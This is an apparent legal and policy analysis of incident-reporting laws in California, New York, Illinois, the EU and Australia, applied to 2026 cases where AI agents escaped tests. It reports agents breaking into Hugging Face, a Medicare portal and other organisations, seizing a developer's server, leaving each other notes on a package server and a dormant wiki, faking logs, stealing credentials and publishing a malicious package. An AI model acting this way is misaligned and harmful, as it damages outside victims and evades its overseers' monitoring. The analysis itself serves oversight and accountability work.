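New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but the event that starts it may matter more. A developer in California can argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until somebody concluded that one had occurred. In New York, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has reached that conclusion. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents using a shared server as a message board and let the test continue. If those facts had pointed clearly enough to a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have passed on 30 June. They probably didn't, because the staff hadn't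 yet found that the agents controlled the server. The rule still discourages companies from leaving alerts unexamined.

New York's faster deadline would have mattered in July only if the intrusion met the definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena describe the three states' definitions as identical, so the same doubts about the fourth kind of incident apply. Wiley's summary suggests that New York's definition may be slightly narrower than California's, because it counts a model's evasion of control only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". That wording is also circular, since it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI would therefore have had much the same argument for not reporting if the RAISE Act had been in force.

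New York can respond to that problem more easily because its new office can issue regulations requiring additional reports, including further information after a critical safety incident. The office might be able to use that power to collect reports of less serious events. California's equivalent power only allows it to accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the statute's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so lowering the threshold for a critical safety incident will require another bill.

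According to KPMG (2026), Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026 and based it on the California and New York laws. It defines a critical safety incident the same way, so it might not have covered the July intrusion either. Its main addition is a requirement for independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has one. An auditor might have asked why the test continued after 27 June, which OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research did not cover. However, an audit would reveal an intrusion too slowly to help a company while an agent is in its servers.

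Federal rules could also override all three laws. KPMG warns of possible challenges under a presidential executive order on state AI laws, and Congress is considering its own AI bills.

### No warning for the organisation broken into

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the organisation its model has harmed. The developer reports to the state, and the statute lists no private companies among the bodies to which the state may forward the report. New York's reports also go to a government office, which may share them with other agencies. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving governments the power to warn vulnerable companies, which would partly fill this gap.

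In the earlier example of the AI lab and the dental booking firm, suppose the lab discovers on Monday 7 September that its agent has copied the patient file, and that this somehow counts as a critical safety incident. The lab must report it by Thursday 10 September under New York's rule and by Tuesday 22 September under California's. The California report could describe the theft without naming the booking firm, and the lab could comply fully with the law without telling the firm about the break-in.

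Better information sharing between governments would help only indirectly. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could help officials in Illinois or California notice that several developers are having the same kind of failure, but the booking firm would still depend on someone deciding to notify it.

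### How high the threshold should be

A high threshold keeps the number of reports small. If the 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI are typical, a law that covered them all could send a state office hundreds of reports a year from a handful of companies. Most would probably describe agents that misbehaved without hurting anyone, and officials might miss the few that mattered. Keeping so many reports in one place would also raise the security worry that participants in CISA's town halls voiced about CIRCIA.

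There was also a political reason. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier, more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was written to be both meaningful and something the governor would sign. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding AI bills failed and modest ones that reflected existing industry practice became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

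That defence is a persuasive argument for choosing disclosure over detailed safety rules, but it doesn't justify a threshold that excludes most incidents. A government will usually hear about an AI system that has killed people, even without a reporting law. It is likely to miss incidents in which an agent escaped and did little damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent agent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

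The events before the July intrusion support GovAI's recommendation. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. Under a near-miss rule with California's 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report this by around 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and take it to the company's lawyers. The staff who handled the later alerts might then have learned of it.

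Arnold and Llerena's objection to triggers that depend on the results of an investigation applies directly to the fourth kind. The July case supports their objection, since the evidence of faked logs appeared more than a month after the intrusion. They would widen the trigger but require little in the first report, and use the narrow definitions only for more burdensome disclosures.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, falls between the law's defenders and its critics. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and values it mainly as a source of evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks what they disclose. But the report concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and it counts how incident reports are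 sorted among the decisions that will shape the system for years. If the law's purpose is to produce evidence, a year in which agents broke into several companies without clearly triggering a report is a strong argument against the current definition of a reportable incident.

The volume of reports is a legitimate concern, but companies can manage it. A California report consists of four short items. Even if each report took one employee a full working day, 80 of them would take about four months, which a company of OpenAI's size can handle. A trigger based on access to someone else's computer would also exclude agents that misbehaved only inside their sandbox. The state could then reserve its longer questions for the cases that look serious. OpenAI now wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

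Lowering the threshold for incidents would leave the computing threshold in place. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that independent reporting should extend to smaller and openly available models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that models anyone can download and run locally could power a worm that spreads itself from device to device and changes its strategy as it goes. California's SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models. But if such a worm ran on a model from a company that had never trained a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the company or the person who released the worm to report anything.

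## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

According to California's Office of Emergency Services, OpenAI had no duty to report the July 2026 intrusion to the state. OpenAI did report it in Europe under the EU's AI Act, which also puts the duty on the company that made the model. The Act sets a lower threshold of harm than California does, but its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention hacking, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal tests.

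Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report what they know and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider still has this duty when a customer runs the agent, and the duty covers companies based outside the EU that sell their models there. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only the EU and China had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

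### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

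The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. If an escaped agent leaves a hospital's passwords in a public file, and a criminal uses them to shut down a ward where a patient then dies, the developer probably must report a serious incident. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition, because engineers can eventually restore most networks.

Fundamental rights are the hardest part to apply. The infringement doesn't have to be serious, and the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so the theft of the dental patients' phone numbers in the earlier example might qualify. But somebody must have infringed an obligation, and perhaps nobody did if the booking firm's security was adequate and the AI lab wasn't a controller of the data. A data protection authority might need a year to decide whether anyone did, and the lab can't wait that long because its report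 is due without undue delay.

The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list unauthorised access. If an agent broke into a hundred companies and only read their files, the developer's duty to report would depend on what harm followed. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

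The Commission has interpreted the definition, but for a different duty under Article 73. That article requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. A hacking benchmark isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not have covered OpenAI's test. Article 73 also won't take practical effect soon, because the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. That agreement, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the pending changes to the GDPR and, according to HSF Kramer, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

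The European Commission (2025) states that its draft guidance of September 2025 does not cover Article 55. The guidance is still useful because the article it does cover relies on the same definition of a serious incident. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the relevant factors for harm to property are the significance of the damaged property and whether the damage is permanent. For harm to the environment, the relevant factor is whether damage to ecosystems is irreversible or long-lasting.

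### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay" in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the AI Office published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. The table shows the code's deadlines for a first report, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| What the model led to | One of the Act's four harms? | First report due within |
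|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | Not in itself | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

Each deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, probably because the attacker may still be moving through other people's systems.

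The other deadlines match those in Article 73, but the five-day deadline has no equivalent there, and its scope is unclear. On a narrow reading, a breach must also cause one of the Act's four harms, so the code only shortens the deadline. The code's glossary supports this reading by giving the Act's definitions priority. On a wider reading, a serious breach is reportable even if it causes none of those harms. This reading fits the code's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks and which signatories are told to consider when interpreting the code. One of the risks they must assess is offensive hacking. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

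A court would probably prefer the narrow reading, since a voluntary code can't extend a statute. But a company that has promised to report serious cyberattacks within five days would have little credibility if it argued that one wasn't an incident.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and anything the company recommends that the authorities do. If the company doesn't know some of this yet, it must record what is missing. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. By then it must also give the AI Office an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed, and any related patterns it has noticed.

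The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The code contains the same assurance, which should give companies less reason to argue that a doubtful case falls below the threshold.

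### Who signed, and what signing means

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter, but Meta has declined. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show by other means that its procedures are adequate. Meta may also receive more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

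Signing doesn't prove compliance either. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes the code as a guide for demonstrating compliance, not as conclusive evidence of it. A signatory that reports on the eighth day has therefore broken its commitment under the code, but hasn't necessarily broken the law. The commitment still matters in practice because the European Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*. A signatory that missed the code's deadline would find it hard to argue that it had reported without undue delay.

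### Did the July intrusion qualify?

OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on Monday 20 July 2026. If the five-day deadline applied, its first report was due by Saturday 25 July.

Arguably, the report was due earlier. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that someone had taken full control of an internal server, and they soon connected the attack with OpenAI's agents. The code's glossary includes AI models among the insiders who might attack a developer, so a model that seizes its developer's server could count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the responders knew that day that the agents were responsible, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. However, the only harm known on 5 July was to OpenAI's own research network, which weakens the argument.

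The case is less clear under the Act's definition alone. Nobody died, and Hugging Face recovered, so any disruption was reversible. Like the GDPR duties, the fundamental rights test depends on whether the agents took personal data, which is unclear from the public accounts.

That leaves harm to property. Hugging Face had to secure its servers, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists, but lawyers in many European countries distinguish damage to property from purely financial loss, and an investigator's bill normally counts as financial loss. The agents also mostly copied files and left the originals intact. The case for property harm would be stronger for a customer such as the small drug company imagined earlier, whose unpublished model was worth a lot because nobody else had it. If the agents had posted a copy in a public dataset, the loss of secrecy would have been permanent,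 and permanence is one of the factors in the draft guidance, though a court would still have to accept that a secret is property.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. They seem right that the July intrusion was reportable for a company that signed the code, because it is hard to see it as anything other than a serious cyberattack. Without the code, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it owed no report.

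### Whether the Act covers a test

The Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), also leaves out models used only for those purposes before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. On that view, a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test wouldn't have to report the escape under Article 55, however much damage it caused.

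The exemption fits the July facts only partly. According to HSF Kramer, the models under test were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, which implies that Sol was already on sale. OpenAI had weakened Sol's safeguards for the test, but under the code a version with few or no safeguards still counts as the same model. If Sol's agents were among those that entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI couldn't rely on the exemption for those agents.

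For the unreleased model, the lawyers have the stronger argument. The code applies its reporting commitment to a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release, but the Act's definitions take priority. The Act's exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, a phrase it uses for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. A lawyer for the Commission might argue that the incident qualifies because Hugging Face's servers were real, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

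This is a bad result for a law about systemic risk, because the exemption covers the period when an escape would be most dangerous. Developers test their most capable models before release, often with the safeguards turned down. The AI Office might still learn of an incident later, because the code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, which must take past incidents into account.

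### The duty before 2 August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls that year a grace period. In July 2026 a provider therefore had a binding duty but faced no penalty for ignoring it. The AI Office could talk to companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes, but it could not compel them to hand over documents.

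The Commission probably can't fine a company for a late report filed before 2 August, because the power to fine didn't yet apply. A company that still hadn't reported by then would be in a weaker position, because its failure continued into the enforcement period. The code's later deadlines also fell in that period. If OpenAI filed its first report on 25 July and hadn't yet resolved the incident, its first update was due by 22 August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission can also demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model.

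### What OpenAI reported, and the wiki

OpenAI filed a report, although its technical report doesn't mention one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and GovAI also writes that it notified the EU authorities. Neither gives a date. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told it of their incidents before these became public. If that is accurate, OpenAI contacted the Commission on 20 or 21 July, well within five days. But that private message wasn't necessarily a formal report, so the filing date is still unknown.

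Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported a second episode, in which its agents had used a dormant German-language wiki as a makeshift discussion forum. Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki and that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed this on 7 September. Euractiv, which covered the Commission's warning to the industry that month, reported that OpenAI had filed about Hugging Face and not about the wiki. Euractiv is more reliable because it is a news organisation with its own access to the Commission's spokespeople, while Hennis writes for a company that sells compliance training. Regnier was probably confirming the Hugging Face report when attention was on the wiki.

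Hennis's legal point is still right despite the mistake. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the wiki, because agents exchanging messages on an abandoned website hadn't killed anyone, stopped a power station or done serious harm to property. At most it was a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risks, but they don't have to report each one.

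They do have to include connected patterns, such as data on near misses, in their full report on a serious incident. The wiki therefore arguably belonged in OpenAI's later reports on Hugging Face. Agents had been leaving each other notes on OpenAI's package server since May, and the wiki showed that they also did so on other people's websites.

Euractiv's own story was about a third episode. Independent security researchers had revealed that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI hadn't filed a report. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of EU rules, but concedes that the law isn't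 clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. On the known facts, that doubt is more persuasive than the claim of a breach, because an attempt that harmed nobody fits none of the four categories.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Companies can now be fined for giving misleading answers.

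### What the Act leaves out

The AI Act goes further than breach law because it covers the company that can explain the agent's behaviour. It also requires a fuller report than California's law. A report like OpenAI's should give the AI Office the root cause, which Hugging Face could not have worked out from its own logs.

The threshold still suits agents poorly, because the extent of the harm may depend on the victim's records or a court's view of what property is. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating that a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable in itself, though only legislators could bring tests of unreleased models clearly within the Act. The number of reports should be manageable, since the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to fifteen companies. They also thought the AI Office needed many more staff and recommended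 expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

The public learns very little from these reports. The Act treats them as confidential, and even the list of incidents OpenAI reported emerged only because journalists asked. Confidentiality is reasonable for technical details that could help an attacker, but disclosing the filing date and the kind of incident wouldn't help one. GovAI also points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation, so the AI Office starts from the developer's account of what went wrong.

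Like the state laws, Article 55 and the code don't require the developer to warn the organisation its agents entered, and the AI Office has no deadline for passing a warning on. The code's closest provision is the part of the report where the developer recommends actions to the authorities. The developer could use this part to ask for help reaching a victim it can't identify or contact.

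## The Medicare portal in Australia and other victims told by the developer

No law clearly requires companies to warn the victim, so they decide for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). This mattered less in July 2026 because Hugging Face had found the intruder itself. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its servers that June. It learned of the breach from an email OpenAI sent nearly twelve weeks later.

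### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding this figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. It found a way to run commands on the server of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes health spending data. OpenAI's main public account of the incident is its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays most of it.

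The best source for what happened next is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline and puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
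|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has recorded it, 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI's record, 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 2.42 a.m. on 10 September | 29 days |
| Email | Agency staff open it, 2.12 p.m. on 11 September | 35½ hours |
| Staff open the email | Agency tells the national cyber security centre, 15 September | 4 days |
| Email | Prime minister's office and national cyber coordinator hear of it, 19 September | 9 days |
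| Email | Agency first contacts OpenAI for details, 22 September | 12 days |
| Email | Prime minister announces the breach, 24 September | 14 days |

Notice came 83 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days neither organisation knew of the break-in, and for the other 29 only OpenAI did. Press reports usually give the delay as 84 days because they combine an American date with an Australian one.

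According to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to give notice. He also objected that OpenAI had sent the notice to an address for public tips about security flaws, which the agency checked once a day. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met Altman that month and later said that Altman had not raised the matter, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Albanese's complaint about the method is fair, because a company with that access to ministers could have found someone to telephone.

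The choice of address also affected the agency's response. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability" and went to the people who handle vulnerabilities, so they treated it as one. They spent 14 and 15 September confirming the flaw, and began repairing it. That is the right response to a stranger's tip, but this email came from OpenAI, whose agent had already used the flaw. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and the agency took twelve days to ask for details. This is the hardest part of the government's delay to excuse, since OpenAI had the record of what its agent had done on the server.

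Auditors had already found in 2024 that Services Australia was unprepared for a significant cyber incident, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The last five days, between the prime minister's office learning of the breach and the public announcement, probably did little harm, because ordinary Australians had nothing to do in response. The earlier silence within government was riskier because other agencies might have had the same flaw or the same intruder.

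### What the agent reached

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found "no evidence" that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. According to Gibson, OpenAI's statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI still maintained that nobody's medical records were involved.

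The credentials are the most important item on that list, because anyone at the agency who relied on the email had less reason to change the server's passwords straight away. OpenAI has not publicly explained the discrepancy. The most likely explanation is that it kept investigating and found more.

Another apparent dispute has mostly been resolved. When Albanese announced that the agent had written files to an internal server, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account didn't support him. But OpenAI had already admitted to the test file in the private email, which the public hadn't yet seen. Making a server run your commands is hacking whatever the server is for, although Novaknown thought the word "hack" went beyond the established facts because the portal exists to give statistics to anonymous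 visitors.

OpenAI's review turned up activity at three other Australian bodies, and it is much less clear-cut:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that the public crime-mapping tool gives to every visitor's browser, and got back system settings and job logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and the reporting system's configuration.
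- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. What they downloaded appears to have been public.

OpenAI says it can't tell how open the Victorian information was meant to be, because that depends on the health agency's policies. A disclosure duty triggered by access to someone else's computer would clearly cover the Medicare portal, while the Victorian case would depend on whether a key left where others could find it counts as permission. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

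### Why Australian notification law didn't apply

Australia's Privacy Act requires government agencies and most larger businesses to report a breach of personal information to the privacy regulator and the people affected if the breach is likely to cause someone serious harm. An organisation that only suspects such a breach has up to 30 days to assess it. Spending per person across a community isn't normally personal information, and neither is a server's source code or the password to a database. If the agent took nothing else, Services Australia did not have to notify anyone under the Act.

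That follows from the law's purpose, which is to let people protect themselves. People don't need to do so when an agent has read a table of average spending on eczema cream. But the law also leaves out a breach in which an outsider gained control of a government server and took credentials, which could have been the first stage of something much worse. The agency told the national cyber security centre because of government security policy, under which agencies are expected to report cyber incidents promptly, and not because of breach law.

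OpenAI's email of 10 September seems to have been voluntary. The Privacy Act puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the information, so if the agent had copied patient records, Services Australia, not OpenAI, would have had to report the breach of its server. Australia's critical infrastructure law sets reporting deadlines of 12 and 72 hours, but only for incidents affecting the reporting organisation's own assets. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires businesses to report ransom payments, and nobody had paid a ransom.

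A proposed power would not quite have covered this case. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the agency might be able to force third parties to quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. The proposal was aimed at companies that had lost such data to a hacker. Here the third party had itself broken in, and no identifiers are known to have been taken.

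### The review and the planned legislation

On the day he announced the breach, Albanese ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from his department (PM&C) asked officials to examine reporting thresholds and pathways, what AI companies should have to notify, and whether existing offences were adequate. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese also sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

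The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. It has withheld the full report, for what Albanese suggested were national security reasons, so the public has no independent account of the break-in or the agency's response. The relevant recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no new duty and sets no start date, so the headline on The Express Tribune's copy of the Reuters story, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), is slightly premature.

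The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It would create a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Notifying the government would have informed the victim of the Medicare portal breach, because the victim was part of the government. If the agent had entered a private clinic's server, an official would still have had to pass the notice on to the clinic.

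### Anthropic's search of its test records

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and by 30 July had announced three incidents. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations. All six took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company Anthropic uses for evaluations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online, and neither company knew.

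In the most serious incident, four runs attacked a real company because a fictional target shared its domain name. They extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package on the public registry PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them was a security company's malware scanner. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

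The third incident is the most interesting for disclosure. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a web application, then concluded that the system was real and stopped. The transcript recorded that conclusion immediately, so a monitor that looked for such statements could have alerted somebody the same day. But the runs lacked the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its released models.

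| | Occurred | Operator discovered it | Victim told | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI, in old records |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Earliest in April | After 21 July | Within days | Anthropic, in old records |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |

Anthropic is often credited with moving quickly, and it did once it had discovered the breaches. But an organisation that Claude entered in April waited between 12 and 17 weeks for a warning, at least as long as Services Australia waited. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone looked at the transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler comments that "logs no one queries are archaeology". The firm adds that the victims in both companies' cases failed to spot the activity themselves. This is true of at least some of the victims in Anthropic's cases, but Hugging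 Face did spot it.

Searching old records can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's review did with a fourth break-in. OpenAI had far more to search because its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. That volume helps explain why OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only in August, but it doesn't explain why the company then took another 29 days to send an email.

Developers aren't the only ones who run agents in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has also disclosed unsanctioned actions by agents, and is probably one of the government evaluators that GovAI mentions. Such an evaluator operates the agent and holds the transcripts, but the duties in the US state laws and Article 55 of the EU AI Act fall on the company that trained or supplied the model. If an agent escapes an institute's test, the institute knows the most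 about the incident but may have no duty under any of these laws. Irregular's case raises the same problem, and a contract between developer and evaluator should specify which of them warns the victim.

### Whether the operator owes a warning anyway

Without a statute, a victim would have to rely on the law of negligence. Common-law courts don't generally require people to warn strangers of danger, but they make an exception for someone who caused the danger. The American version of this exception is in section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it doesn't bind them. Under section 39, a person whose earlier conduct, "even though not tortious, creates a continuing risk of physical harm" of a kind typical of that conduct must take reasonable care to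 prevent or reduce the harm. For example, a lorry driver whose load falls onto a dark road can't just drive away and leave it there, even if the driver wasn't at fault.

The words "even though not tortious" make section 39 useful here because they would extend it to an operator who took every sensible precaution but whose agent escaped anyway. A careless operator may already be liable for the break-in and its foreseeable consequences, including those that a prompt warning would have avoided.

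It has three limits that matter for agents. The harm must be physical, meaning injury to people or damage to land or tangible things. If an agent had altered the settings on a hospital's infusion pumps, its operator would clearly have to call the hospital. Copied statistics and stolen passwords don't qualify unless they are likely to lead to physical harm.

The risk must also be ongoing. Credentials in an agent's working files pose an ongoing risk, as does anything the agent planted on the server, but a file it read once and discarded may not.

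Section 39 also applies only if the operator created the risk. OpenAI's agent found the flaw in the Medicare portal but didn't create it. Section 39 might therefore require an operator to warn about what its agent took or left behind, but not about the flaw the agent used to get in, which is what the victim most needs to repair.

American courts are usually reluctant to hold people liable for carelessly causing purely financial losses. In one exception, in 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of the medical centre UPMC sue it over stolen personal data, reasoning that UPMC had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it insecurely. A victim of an agent could argue that running a hacking test creates at least as obvious a risk. But UPMC had chosen to hold its employees' data, whereas an agent's operator has no earlier relationship with the victim.

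Services Australia would probably sue under Australian law, where its argument is somewhat better. In Perre v Apand (1999), the High Court held a company that had supplied diseased seed to a farm liable to neighbouring potato growers who lost access to an export market. Their loss was purely financial, but the company knew of the risk to an identifiable group that couldn't protect itself. By 12 August OpenAI knew which agency its agent had entered, and the agency could do little about the break-in until it knew of it.

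Even then the agency could recover only for harm that an earlier warning would have prevented. It would have had to investigate and repair the server no matter when the email arrived. If nobody else used the flaw or the credentials between 12 August and 10 September, the delay may have caused almost no loss that a court would compensate. Negligence law would penalise late notice only if something else went wrong in the meantime, which makes it a poor substitute for a deadline. Britain, whose common law has the same roots, has a similar gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists both mandatory incident reporting and "liability and redress" among what is missing from the country's approach to AI.

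### What discourages an early warning

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written to the agency. The basic difficulty with relying on goodwill is that a victim who never learns of a break-in can't sue over it, so in a case like this one nearly all of the operator's legal exposure begins when it sends the warning.

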